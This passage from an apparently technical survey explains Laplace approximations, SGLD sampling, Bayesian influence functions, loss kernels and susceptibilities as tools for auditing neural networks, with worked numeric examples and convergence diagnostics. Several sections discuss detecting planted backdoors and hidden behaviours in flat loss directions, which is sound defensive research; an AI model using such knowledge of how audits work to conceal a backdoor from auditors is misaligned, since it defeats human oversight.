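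EK-FAC refines K-FAC by keeping its eigenvectors and re-estimating the curvature along each one. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) measured how much error each simplification adds to the curvature. In its three breakdowns, going from EK-FAC to plain K-FAC contributed 41% to 60% of the error, going from exact layer blocks to EK-FAC contributed 27% to 51%, and ignoring the links between layers contributed only 7% to 13%. Data attribution quality fell in the same order, and differed little between the true Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix.

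Low-rank forms suit networks with few steep directions. For the image classifier that Kühn and Rosenow examined, storing the roughly 900 steep directions takes 370 million numbers, compared with 169 billion for the full matrix. All other directions receive the prior variance 1/γ, which is accurate only if their curvature h is small enough that nβh is far below γ. With nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1, a curvature of 0.0001 reduces the variance to 0.12, but a low-rank form that drops this direction leaves the variance at 1. Such errors could matter for auditing, because Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that hidden behaviours must lie mostly in flat directions.

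Daxberger and colleagues made the last-layer version their default because it typically predicted better than a Gaussian over all the weights when applied to a trained network. It is a poor default for an auditor because it can hide differences in mechanism. In the made-up airplane classifier, wings raised the score through the weight w1 and a checkerboard through w2, with w1 = w2. If we add a final weight v that multiplies the score, v receives the same input for both pictures. When only v varies, the two outputs therefore have a correlation of 1, even though they depend on different earlier weights.

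### Linearised predictions

Sampling weights from a Gauss-Newton Gaussian and running the real network with them often works badly. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the result as severe underfitting, meaning the sampled networks no longer fit the data.

A network with two weights shows why. Its output is f = w1w2, the target is 1, the loss is ½(f − 1)², and w* = (1, 1). The loss is zero all along the curve w1w2 = 1, but the Gauss-Newton matrix captures only the curve's tangent line at w*. With γ = 1, a draw one standard deviation along that line lands at about (1.71, 0.29), where the output is 0.5. At two standard deviations, the output is −1. If nβ = 1,000, draws from the Gaussian have an average loss of about 0.375, against roughly 0.0005 for the localised posterior, which follows the curve. *Riemannian Laplace approximations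 for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) describes this kind of failure, in which the Gaussian puts probability where the posterior has very little.

The usual remedy changes the network instead of the Gaussian. It replaces the output with its linear approximation

f_lin(w) = f(w*) + J(w − w*)

for which the Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact Hessian. The outputs are then Gaussian, with mean f(w*) and covariance JΣJᵀ. In the example, f_lin = w1 + w2 − 1, which stays at 1 along the line. For last-layer versions the remedy changes nothing, since the outputs are already linear in those weights.

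Linearising the network improves predictions, but the auditor is then studying a linear model that agrees with the network only near w*. This model omits any coupling that arises because one weight changes the effect of another.

### Adapters for language models

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) made the method practical for language models. It freezes a weight matrix W0 and learns a small correction:

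W = W0 + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are thin matrices, r is their rank, and α is a fixed scale. For a square matrix with 3,584 rows and r = 8, the correction has about 57,000 weights instead of 12.8 million. Laplace-LoRA, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, fine-tunes these corrections and then fits a Kronecker-factored Gaussian around them.

Even this is large, because the K-FAC factor for the inputs to A has 3,584² entries, as many as the original matrix and 448 times as many as A itself. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, explain that Laplace-LoRA therefore truncates the factors and also needs gradients at test time. Its advantage is that it trains no additional parameters. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a later benchmark by Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), includes Laplace-LoRA in a test suite for text models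 with up to 14 billion weights.

A Gaussian fitted after fine-tuning describes the fine-tuned model, which is awkward for auditing the original. Jiang and Park (2026), in *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, instead fit the Gaussian at the released checkpoint, without training an adapter. They set the adapter matrix B to zero, so the Gaussian is centred exactly on the released model. They aim for better-calibrated text generation, but an auditor could use the same construction.

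### Choosing the prior precision

Users of Laplace methods commonly search for the prior precision that gives the best predictions on held-out data. Informative coupling scores are a different goal, so there is no reason to expect the same value to produce them.

Daxberger and colleagues prefer to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior, which the Laplace approximation supplies as a by-product. This works for an ordinary prior centred on zero but not for the localised posterior. With the prior centred on a minimum w*, the approximation is

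Z(γ) ≈ exp(−nβL(w*)) × ∏ √(γ / (nβh_i + γ))

with one factor for each curvature h_i. Raising γ brings every factor closer to 1, so the best value is always infinite. A prior centred on zero would add a penalty that grows with γ and stops this. The localised prior has no such penalty, because it already sits on the answer.

Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, choose the prior's precision before any fine-tuning. They measure, across pairs of examples, how strongly the pretrained model's errors agree when the corresponding gradients agree. Strong agreement suggests that one sizeable change in the weights would correct many errors together, which calls for a wider prior. At fixed α, their recommended precision falls with the square root of the adapter's rank. This method is principled for someone about to fine-tune a model, but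 an auditor is studying the model as it stands and has no intended change to match.

### Where the Gaussian fails

At the centre of the cross-shaped minimum of w1²w2², the Hessian is zero, so Σ = I/γ and the Gaussian is the same as the prior.

With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, draws from this Gaussian have an average loss of 1. The average under the localised posterior is about 0.0004, because its draws stay close to the two axes. When w2 is 1, for example, w1 has a standard deviation of 0.02 under the localised posterior and 1 under the Gaussian. The Gaussian also gives the wrong coupling scores. Suppose the loss is w1² on one input and w2² on another. The correlation between these losses is about −0.12 under the localised posterior, where the two weights are rarely both large, and zero under the Gaussian.

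Jiang and Park's construction has a similar problem in a real language model. When B is zero, changing A has no effect on the network, so the curvature for A is zero and its Gaussian comes from the prior alone. But B also varies between draws, and A affects the output whenever B is nonzero. The Gaussian treats A and B as independent.

A flat direction in the loss does not by itself make the Laplace approximation inaccurate. If the loss never depends on a weight, whatever values the other weights take, then under a Gaussian prior both the localised posterior and its Laplace approximation give that weight its prior distribution. *On the Convergence of the Laplace Approximation* (2019) finds that, when the Hessian has zero eigenvalues, the approximation can converge only if the relevant marginal distribution, averaged over the other directions, is Gaussian. The approximation fails on the cross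 because the width available to one weight depends on the value of the other.

The Laplace approximation also gets the marginal likelihood wrong at such points. At a regular minimum with d weights and n examples, the marginal likelihood shrinks in proportion to n^(−d/2), apart from the factor for the best fit. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) calls this formula "egregiously inappropriate" for neural networks and gives the general formula, n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), where λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. For the cross, λ is 1/2 and m is 2. When n increases from a thousand to a million, the value for a regular minimum with two weights falls by a factor of 1,000, but the value for the cross falls by a factor of only about 16.

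A strong prior can hide the difference between the Gaussian and the posterior it approximates. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used γ = 10,000 and nβ = 100 for their image classifiers. At those settings the Gaussian for the cross is almost exactly right, because the prior dominates both distributions. In a real network, the loss would need a curvature of 100 along a direction to halve the variance there. Plain Gaussian noise might have detected much the same backdoors, but they did not include it among their baselines.

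### Can a simple Gaussian replace sampling?

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran such a control on a different task. They studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, using susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data distribution. For each of 780,000 tokens in context and each of the model's 32 components, they computed the covariance between an observable of that component and the loss on the token. They then grouped tokens with similar responses. For the control, they set nβ to zero, so the draws came from a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions.

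| Measure | Sampled posterior | Equal-variance Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
| Variance in the first principal component | 71% | 87% |
| Average cluster size | 976 | 567 |
| Average variety of tokens in a cluster (entropy) | 1.23 | 0.94 |

The first principal component is the pattern that accounts for the most variation, so a higher share means that the components responded more alike. Individual scores from the two methods had low to moderate correlation. The sampled posterior separated opening quotation marks from closing ones, but the Gaussian did not. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the shape of the loss matters, though they acknowledge that there is no clear measure of cluster quality. The Gaussian's failure to separate the quotation marks is more persuasive than the totals, because a count of 510 is not in itself better than 288.

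However, this Gaussian ignored curvature, so the experiment does not test the full Laplace approximation. The difference could be large. For example, if two directions have curvatures of 10 and 0.1, with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, equal-variance noise raises the average loss 100 times as much along the steep direction as along the flat one. The Laplace Gaussian raises it only about twice as much, because it gives the steep direction a smaller variance. If a few steep directions dominated the control and made the components look alike, the Laplace approximation might, without any sampling, recover much of what was lost.

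Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the full Laplace approximation with SGLD on the same audit task. Daxberger and colleagues compared how well a last-layer Laplace approximation and a stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian sampler spot unfamiliar images from the network's confidence. For a classifier of small colour photographs, the AUROC was 0.922 for Laplace, 0.906 for the sampler and 0.921 for the unaltered network. Laplace therefore barely improved on the unaltered network, and the test used confidence rather than a coupling score. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* also used both kinds of method, but to predict sleep stages. Kreer and colleagues compared sampled covariances with EK-FAC, which both assumes a quadratic loss and compresses the curvature, so either simplification could explain a difference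 between the two methods.

The missing experiment would take little compute on a small network. Lyons Keenan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights and computed its full Hessian to check their theory. Inverting that matrix would give Laplace scores to compare with SGLD scores for the same images.

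## How do weight samples show which data an output depends on?

Whether an auditor draws weights with SGLD or from a Gaussian, the next step is to compute the covariance between the loss on some data and an observable of the model's output. This covariance gives the exact rate at which the observable's average would change if the data counted for slightly more.

### The covariance identity

Give every training example i a weight ρ_i, where 1 means that it counts as usual and 0 means that it does not count at all. The posterior becomes

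p_ρ(w) ∝ φ(w) exp(−β Σ_j ρ_j ℓ_j(w))

where ℓ_j(w) is the loss on example j. When every weight is 1, the sum equals nL(w) and this is the usual posterior. The prior φ can be anything, including the Gaussian centred on w*.

The average of an observable O(w) is a ratio of two integrals, E[O] = N/Z, with

N = ∫ O(w) φ(w) exp(−β Σ_j ρ_j ℓ_j(w)) dw

and Z the same integral without O(w). Differentiating with respect to ρ_i brings a factor of −βℓ_i(w) into each integral, so

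∂N/∂ρ_i = −βZ E[Oℓ_i] and ∂Z/∂ρ_i = −βZ E[ℓ_i]

The quotient rule then gives

∂E[O]/∂ρ_i = −β(E[Oℓ_i] − E[O]E[ℓ_i]) = −β Cov(O, ℓ_i)

The left side describes the effect of changing the data, but the right side can be estimated from samples of the current posterior alone. One set of samples therefore gives the response to reweighting any example, without retraining.

Suppose, for example, that only two weight settings, A and B, have nonzero probability, and they are equally likely. Example i has a loss of 0.1 under A and 0.3 under B, and the observable O is 1 under A and 0 under B. With β = 1, the covariance between the loss and O is 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.05, so the average of O rises by 0.05 per unit increase in the example's weight. Removing the example changes its weight by −1, which should lower the average from 0.5 to 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.4502.

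A derivative is reliable only for small changes, though. If the loss under B were 4.1, the same calculation would predict an average of −0.5 after removal, which is impossible. The exact average would be 0.018.

Physicists call this identity the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. In Elliott and Murfet's grid of magnets, it relates the covariances to the effect of an applied magnetic field. Statisticians have long used it too, and Elliott and Murfet trace that history through work on how much Bayesian conclusions depend on the prior and a 2018 method that used the identity to correct the error bars of a faster approximation.

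The identity is exact, but it describes an ideal Bayesian learner, not how the network was trained. In the localised posterior, the Gaussian stays centred on w* when ρ_i changes, and w* came from training with example i at full weight. Part of that example's contribution therefore remains even after the example is "removed". The identity also applies only to the data the sampler used for its gradients. If an auditor lacks the training set and samples on a trusted set, the scores show how the posterior would respond to changes in the trusted set. Experiments are needed to show whether the scores predict the results of real retraining.

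### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer and colleagues define the Bayesian influence function of example i on an observable O as

BIF(i, O) = −Cov(ℓ_i, O)

This leaves out the factor β, which Elliott and Murfet keep in their primer. Omitting β doesn't change the ranking of examples, but it does change the estimated size of an effect. With nβ = 72,000 and a million examples, β is 0.072, so omitting it overstates the effect of one unit of weight by a factor of about 14.

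The observable is often the loss on a query, an output the auditor wants to explain. A negative influence then means that more weight on example i would lower that loss.

Examples whose losses vary a lot can dominate the raw covariances. Kreer and colleagues therefore also use a normalised form, which is minus the correlation:

Corr(ℓ_i, O) = Cov(ℓ_i, O) / √(Var(ℓ_i) Var(O))

A helpful example has a negative influence but a positive correlation, so the signs are easy to confuse. The published pseudocode for the Bayesian influence function adds to the confusion by returning the covariance without its minus sign. Normalising also removes information about the size of the effect, so an example whose loss barely moves can have a correlation near 1 with a query, even though reweighting it would change almost nothing.

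A language model's loss on a passage is the sum of its losses on the tokens (the words and word fragments it predicts one at a time). The covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances, so the influence of one passage on another splits exactly into influences between pairs of tokens. Two passages of 1,000 tokens each give about a million pairwise scores from the same forward passes. Kreer and colleagues point out that EK-FAC would need a separate scoring pass for every token, which makes it impractical at this level of detail. A token's weight here applies to the loss from predicting it, so setting that weight to zero leaves the token in the text as context for later predictions.

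### The loss kernel

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, drop the distinction between training examples and queries. Their loss kernel is the table of covariances between the losses on any two inputs:

K(z, z′) = Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(z′))

Adam and colleagues write R(z, z′) for the corresponding correlation. The inputs need not come from the training set. The covariance can still be read as an influence for a new input, because the derivative formula also holds at ρ = 0. It then gives the response to adding a very small amount of that input to the data. But Adam and colleagues intend the kernel to measure whether the network handles two inputs similarly, not to trace a behaviour back to its source in the training data as an influence function does.

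Adam and colleagues prove that the covariance between the losses on two examples must be zero in one case. Suppose the weights split into two groups, w_A and w_B, and the loss on each training example depends on only one group. The training loss is then L_A(w_A) + L_B(w_B), so exp(−nβL) is a product of one factor for each group. The Gaussian prior factorises in the same way. The two groups therefore vary independently, and the loss on an example that depends on w_A has zero covariance with the loss on one that depends on w_B. They concede that real networks may not keep their mechanisms in separate weights.

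Two inputs can be coupled even if they share no weights, because the posterior is conditioned on the training data and other examples may make those weights correlated. Suppose the training loss contributes (9/2)(w1 + w2)² to the exponent, with γ = 1. An increase in w1 then keeps the training loss low only if w2 falls, and the two weights have a correlation of −0.9. If one input's loss rises in proportion to w1 and another's in proportion to w2, the two losses have the same correlation.

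Zero covariance does not prove that two mechanisms are separate. For example, if a weight w is distributed symmetrically around zero, a loss that varies in proportion to w has zero covariance with one that varies in proportion to w², even though both depend only on w.

High coupling can also be trivial. Adam and colleagues found that, at some settings, noise in the unembedding weights (the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each label) made the losses on all inputs with the same label rise and fall together. They recovered the labels perfectly by running SGLD for ten steps on an untrained network, which had learned no mechanisms. They therefore ignored links between images with the same label when they drew maps of similar images. An auditor who compares a suspect input with trusted inputs of the same class needs a similar precaution, such as holding the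 last layer fixed.

### Susceptibilities

An auditor may care about a kind of data, such as legal text or computer code, more than about single examples. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, consider mixing a small share h of a new distribution q′ into the training distribution q:

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′

The susceptibility of an observable is its rate of response to this change, divided by nβ. Mixing changes the loss from L to (1 − h)L + hL′, where L′ is the average loss on q′, and the same quotient rule gives

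χ = (1/nβ) ∂E[O]/∂h = −Cov(O, L′ − L)

with the derivative taken at h = 0. The term −L appears because the new data take their share from the old.

The observable determines which part of the model the susceptibility describes. For the whole model, the usual observable is the excess loss L(w) − L(w*). Its average multiplied by nβ is the estimated local learning coefficient, so this susceptibility measures how a shift in the data would change the model's effective complexity.

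For a single component C, such as an attention head, the observable is the same excess loss with every weight outside C fixed at its trained value. Estimating it requires sampling only the weights in C.

The finest version replaces the distribution q′ with a single token y in a context x:

χ_xy = −Cov(O_C, ℓ_xy − L)

Here O_C is the component's observable and ℓ_xy is the loss on that token. Averaging these scores over any token distribution q′ gives the susceptibility to q′. A table with one row per token and one column per component is therefore enough to compute each component's response to any mixture of those tokens.

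Baker and colleagues interpret the sign of a token's susceptibility after subtracting the component's average over all tokens. Suppose a head helps predict a token in the second half of a repeated phrase. Changes to the head's weights that raise the overall loss will tend to raise the loss on that token too, so the covariance is positive and the susceptibility is negative, which they call expression. A positive susceptibility, which they call suppression, means that changes that raise the overall loss tend to make the token more probable. They found no simple relation between susceptibilities and an earlier way of identifying neurons that suppress predictions, so "suppression" is better treated as a name for the sign than as an established mechanism.

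A component's score is also not quite a covariance. According to Elliott and Murfet's primer, the estimate combines a restricted chain, in which only the component varies, with a full chain, in which all the weights vary:

χ̂_xy = −E_C[O_C(ℓ_xy − L)] + E_C[O_C] × E_full[ℓ_xy − L]

Rearranging this gives minus the covariance within the restricted chain, minus E_C[O_C] times the gap between the two chains' averages of ℓ_xy − L. A token can therefore have a large score even if its loss has no covariance with the observable in the restricted chain. Sampling error in either chain also changes the score. The estimate omits an unknown constant for each component. Standardising each component's scores removes the effect of this constant, but prevents the auditor from comparing the overall size of the response across components.

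### Computing the scores

For influence functions and the loss kernel, the calculation adds little to the SGLD loop:

```
for each chain c = 1 to C:
    start at w*, run SGLD, discard the burn-in
    for each draw t = 1 to T:
        for each example i:     A[i, (c,t)] ← loss on i at w
        for each observable k:  O[k, (c,t)] ← value of k at w
subtract from every row of A and O its own mean
covariances  ← A Oᵀ / (CT − 1)
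correlations ← covariances / product of the two rows' standard deviations
```

Each row of A is a loss trace. For the loss kernel, A and O are the same table. All the traces must come from the same draws, because a covariance compares two losses at the same weights. To score a new output later, an auditor must either have stored the sampled weights or repeat the chain exactly.

Most of the extra computation is in the forward passes. For the image classifier Inception-v1, Adam and colleagues ran 15 chains of 500 draws and computed the losses on 10,000 images at every draw, or 75 million losses. This took three hours on four A100 GPUs. Kreer and colleagues note that a program can update the covariances as it runs instead of storing the traces. This saves memory when the draws outnumber the examples.

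Papers differ on how to combine chains. Kreer and colleagues and Adam and colleagues pool all the draws and subtract one overall mean, as above. Baker and colleagues compute a covariance within each chain and average the results. The two methods agree if every chain covers the same distribution, but not otherwise. Suppose the losses on two examples are uncorrelated within each of two chains, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but both losses average 1 in the first chain and 2 in the second. The within-chain correlation is zero and the pooled correlation is 0.96. Computing both takes little extra compute and can reveal such differences between chains. Neither method protects against a burn-in that is too short, because losses that are all still rising will appear correlated.

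Detecting small correlations also requires many draws. With 1,000 independent draws, the estimate of a true correlation of zero typically falls between −0.03 and 0.03. Distinguishing 0.01 from zero takes about 40,000 independent draws. Successive draws from a chain are not independent, so the chain must be longer still.

### The link to classical influence functions

Classical influence functions answer the same question for a single trained network instead of a distribution. If w* is a minimum of the weighted loss, the weighted gradients sum to zero there. Changing ρ_i moves the minimum, and differentiating this condition gives the movement:

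∂w*/∂ρ_i = −H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on example i, and H is now the Hessian of the summed loss. An observable with gradient g′ changes at the rate −g′ᵀH⁻¹g. At a degenerate minimum H has no inverse, so practitioners add a damping term and use (H + γI)⁻¹.

The Laplace approximation leads to almost the same formula. If H now includes the factor β, so that it equals nβ times the Hessian of the average loss, the Gaussian's covariance Σ is (H + γI)⁻¹. The first-order formula that Lyons Keenan and colleagues give for two losses, applied to a loss and an observable, then becomes

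Cov(O, ℓ_i) ≈ g′ᵀΣg = g′ᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹g

With β = 1, the Bayesian influence function therefore equals the damped classical influence function to leading order, with the localisation strength γ as the damping.

Kreer and colleagues also work out what the first-order formula leaves over. When they expand the loss and the observable further, the products of a linear and a quadratic term average to zero, because a Gaussian is symmetric. The quadratic terms together contribute

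½ tr(H_O Σ H_i Σ)

where H_O and H_i are the Hessians of the observable and of the loss on example i. Terms that pair a first derivative with a third are of the same order, and so are corrections for the posterior not being exactly Gaussian.

These leftovers matter most for examples that the network already fits well, because their gradients are close to zero. Suppose two examples both have the loss ½w² and the trained weight is zero. Both gradients vanish, so the classical influence of one on the other is exactly zero. But their losses are identical at every draw, so their correlation is 1. Similarly, the whole-model observable, the training loss, has no gradient at a minimum, so every example has zero classical influence on it. Elliott and Murfet show that its susceptibility depends on the second and third derivatives of the loss. Sampling can therefore detect couplings that the classical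 formula misses, if the sampler is accurate enough.

### A two-weight example

A model with two weights shows how strongly the answer depends on γ. Let H = diag(99, 0), so the first direction is steep and the second is flat. Consider a trusted example t, an ordinary new case c and an abnormal case a, with loss gradients

t = (1, 0), c = (1, 0.1), a = (0.1, 1)

The trusted example depends only on the steep direction. The ordinary case also depends mostly on that direction, while the abnormal case depends mostly on the flat one.

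At γ = 1, the covariance matrix of the weights is diag(0.01, 1). The loss on t has variance 0.01, the loss on c has variance 0.01 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.02, and their covariance is 0.01. Their correlation is 0.01/√(0.01 × 0.02) = 0.71. The same calculation for other pairs and other values of γ gives:

| γ | t with c | t with a | c with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
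| 100 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

At γ = 100, the ordinary case is clearly closer to the trusted example than to the abnormal one. At γ = 1 it is equally close to both, and at γ = 0.01 it is almost indistinguishable from the abnormal one. The model and the data are the same at all three values of γ. With small γ, the weights move so far in the flat direction that the small gradient of 0.1 dominates the loss on c. With very large γ, the curvature stops mattering, and the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

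An auditor might flag any case whose correlation with trusted data falls below 0.8. At γ = 100 this rule flags only the abnormal case, but at γ = 1 it flags the ordinary one too. A threshold can therefore be interpreted only with the γ and nβ that define the score. In this approximation the correlations depend only on the ratio of nβ to γ, so dividing nβ by 100 has the same effect as multiplying γ by 100.

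Published studies use very different ratios of nβ to γ. Hitchcock and Hoogland's deep linear networks had nβ = 72,000 and γ = 1. For Inception-v1, Adam and colleagues used nβ = 20 and γ = 4,000, so the average loss would need a curvature of 200 along a direction to halve the variance there. When they varied γ on the same network, images were grouped largely by colour at low values and by the kind of object shown at high values. Neither grouping is wrong, and Kreer and colleagues suggest varying β and γ to study influence at different scales.

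### Does the score depend on the particular dataset?

Two auditors with different samples of data from the same source will get slightly different scores, even with identical settings. In *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, from May 2026, Elliott and Murfet prove that this difference disappears in a certain limit. They compare the empirical covariance, which uses the loss on n sampled examples, with a population covariance, which uses the average loss over the entire data distribution. As nβ → ∞ and β → 0,

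Cov_emp(O_n, ΔL_n) − Cov_pop(O, ΔL) → 0 in probability

Here ΔL is the change in the loss that a shift in the data causes, and the subscript n marks quantities computed from the sample. "In probability" means the chance of a difference above any fixed size goes to zero. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the average error also goes to zero. The theorem covers degenerate minima, where the classical formula is undefined without damping, and extends to observables for single components.

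In this limit, letting nβ grow concentrates the posterior on the best weights. Letting β shrink removes the effect of the particular sample, because random variation in the sample changes the exponent by an amount of order √β in the region where the posterior concentrates. Choosing β = 1/log n satisfies both conditions. The ordinary Bayesian posterior does not, because β stays at 1, and neither does fixing nβ at 20, however large the dataset is.

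The guarantee covers only the absolute difference between the two covariances, not the relative error. At a regular minimum the covariance itself shrinks in proportion to 1/(nβ), so an estimator that always returned zero would also satisfy it. An auditor needs the ratio of the two covariances to approach 1, which the theorem does not state.

The theorem's assumptions also exclude common cases. The model must depend on its weights through analytic functions, which equal their own Taylor series. This rules out networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and have a kink at zero. The theorem also assumes that the prior is fixed in advance, but the localised posterior's prior is not.

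Finally, the proof assumes exact draws from the posterior. Elliott and Murfet say that the finite step size, the finite chain length and the correlation between successive draws add further error, which they leave aside.

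## Do the samplers reach the distribution they are meant to sample?

Real chains do not produce exact draws from the target distribution, and the size of the error depends on how large a region they have to cover. Global mixing means a chain moves between distant minima of the loss and spends the right share of its time at each. Local mixing means it covers the neighbourhood of one checkpoint in the right proportions. An auditor who studies a single checkpoint needs only local mixing, and samples from a chain that moved to another network would be misleading.

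### How local is the localised posterior?

Suppose the loss has a second minimum, as deep and as wide as the one at w*, at a distance r from it. The Gaussian prior multiplies the second minimum's probability by exp(−γr²/2). With γ = 300 and r = 1, that factor is e^(−150), so a chain that never visits the second minimum is sampling correctly. With γ = 1, the localised posterior gives the second minimum 0.61 times the weight of the first, so a chain that stays near w* covers only part of its target. It stays there because the run is short, not because of the prior.

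A chain's "effective support" is the region it explores in practice. Hitchcock and Hoogland, who used γ = 1, regard the question of what determines this region as central to explaining why local sampling works at all.

The best-known attempt at global mixing, now mostly of historical interest, is the full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran in 2021. Separate chains agreed on most of the network's predictions but disagreed on some individual weights, so the chains had not mixed in weight space. The team also found that the predictions of SGLD and of an ordinary ensemble of separately trained networks were about equally far from the Hamiltonian sampler's.

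### What the diagnostics measure

The loss trace is the simplest diagnostic. Spikes suggest the step size is too large. A flat trace is the usual sign that burn-in is over, but it is weak evidence of mixing because the chain may still be drifting in directions that do not affect the average loss.

Autocorrelation is the correlation between draws a given number of steps apart. If it is multiplied by ρ with each additional step, then T draws estimate an average as precisely as T(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent draws, a number called the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.99, 10,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 50.

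R-hat compares several chains. Let W be the average variance within a chain and B the variance of the chains' means. For long chains,

R-hat ≈ √(1 + B/W)

If all the chains cover the same distribution, the variance between their means, B, is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. If the chain means vary as much as the draws within a chain, R-hat is 1.41. A common standard is an R-hat of at most 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400.

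R-hat works best when the chains start far apart. Auditors usually start every chain at w*, but R-hat can still detect slow drift. In a flat direction, a short chain is almost a random walk. For random walks with a common start, B is twice W on average, which gives an R-hat of about 1.7. This value appears only if R-hat is computed for a quantity that depends on the flat direction. The average loss does not, so its R-hat can be 1.00 while the loss on one unusual example has an R-hat of 1.7. For a coupling score, the relevant check is therefore R-hat on the individual losses in the score. R-hat on the product of their deviations from their means is better still, because the score is an average of that product. No version of R-hat can detect a region that none of the chains has visited.

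### Outputs can mix while weights do not

Two studies from 2026 used networks small enough to run strong samplers on. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) sampled networks with 16 hidden units using the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It ran four chains per network, with 100 to 500 training examples from a simulated task. R-hat for the networks' outputs never exceeded 1.021.

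The weights mixed less well, mainly under the paper's new priors, which push most weights towards zero. With 100 training examples, the median effective sample size was about 0.24 per draw under these priors and 0.90 under a Gaussian prior. The sampler also produced frequent warnings of numerical problems under the new priors and almost none under the Gaussian. Smaller steps and other adjustments generally improved the diagnostics for the weights but did not appreciably change the predictions. This is mildly encouraging for auditors, because the localised posterior has a Gaussian prior, but networks of this size are a very easy case.

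Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*. They trained the same house-price prediction network four times from different random starts, reached four different minima, and started one chain from each. They then checked whether the chains agreed on the test error and on the noise level, a parameter for how far real prices scatter around the prediction.

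With 752 parameters, nearly every sampler passed the usual standard, but with 5,852 the results depended on the sampler. NUTS converged. The ZigZag sampler, which moves each weight at constant speed and reverses its direction at random times, reached an R-hat of at most 1.04, but its effective sample size for the noise level was only 70 to 170 after ten million gradient evaluations per chain. The Boomerang sampler, which moves on elliptical orbits, stayed close to whichever minimum it started from. A Laplace approximation at that minimum sets the size of the orbits. The estimated noise level was too low at all four minima, which made the approximation, and therefore the orbits, too narrow. An auditor who uses the curvature at an overfitted checkpoint to set a sampler's scale could have the same problem.

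For the ZigZag sampler, the test error settled well before the noise level did, so good predictions are poor evidence of convergence. Agreement between chains does not show that any chain moved between minima. Chains around different minima can agree on the test error because networks at those minima predict about equally well. Arnstad and colleagues say that a single chain cannot be expected to visit several minima.

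Symmetry is part of the reason chains agree better on outputs than on weights. If one chain samples a network and another samples the same network with two neurons swapped, R-hat for the swapped weights can be very large, yet every output has the same distribution in both chains. This failure to mix doesn't affect a coupling score, because the covariances between losses are also the same in both chains. Slow movement in a flat direction, however, can distort the covariance between the losses on two particular examples even when it leaves the average loss unchanged.

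### Why convergence proofs do not cover deep networks

Proofs that SGLD converges to its target generally limit how fast the gradient can grow. Hitchcock and Hoogland found two main forms of this condition in the literature. One is the global Lipschitz condition, which requires a constant α such that, for any two weight settings w and w′,

‖∇log p(w) − ∇log p(w′)‖ ≤ α‖w − w′‖

The gradient can then grow no faster than linearly with distance. The other condition requires a function V(w), always at least 1 and with bounded second derivatives, such that

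‖∇V(w)‖² + ‖∇log p(w)‖² ≤ C·V(w)

for some constant C. A function with bounded second derivatives grows at most quadratically, so this condition also limits the gradient to linear growth.

A deep linear network breaks both conditions. Multiplying its N weight matrices gives products of N weights, and squaring the error doubles the degree, so the loss has degree 2N in the weights. Its gradient has degree 2N − 1, which is linear only when N = 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland also prove that, for inputs from a continuous distribution, the highest-degree terms cancel with probability zero. In the smallest example, the loss (w1w2 − 1)² has a gradient that grows like t³ along the line w1 = w2 = t. The localising prior does not help, because it adds only a linear term to the gradient.

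Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a 2011 theorem by Hutzenthaler and colleagues showing that the basic discretised Langevin chain diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly, so the problem is not only a gap in the proofs.

The usual conditions fail because weights in different layers multiply one another, which produces degenerate minima near the solution and makes the loss grow steeply far away. Hitchcock and Hoogland connect the failure to the degenerate minima, but these alone do not cause it. For example, the loss w1², in a model with an unused second weight, has a degenerate minimum and satisfies both conditions. Their proof covers only linear networks with squared error. They expect the conditions to fail for language models, which have nonlinear layers and a different loss, but have not proved it.

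Hitchcock and Hoogland think a proof may be possible for a bounded region, which might seem more relevant to auditors because they sample close to w*. But such a proof would not explain Hitchcock and Hoogland's own results, because nothing in their experiments confines the chain to a bounded region. Kreer and colleagues also accept that the standard guarantees may not hold for their influence scores and that sampling could add a systematic bias. Instead of relying on a proof, researchers can test samplers on networks for which the right answer is known.

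### The local learning coefficient as a test

The local learning coefficient, λ, provides such an answer. If V(s) is the volume of weight settings near w* whose loss exceeds L(w*) by at most s, the full definition from Lau and colleagues is

V(s) ≈ c s^λ (−log s)^(m−1) as s → 0

Here c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m = 1, halving a small s multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so it takes λ more bits to specify a point in the region. An ordinary minimum with d weights has λ = d/2, and a degenerate one usually has a smaller λ. For example, the loss w1²w2⁴ has two weights and λ = 1/4, whereas an ordinary minimum with two weights has λ = 1.

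As a formula, their estimator is

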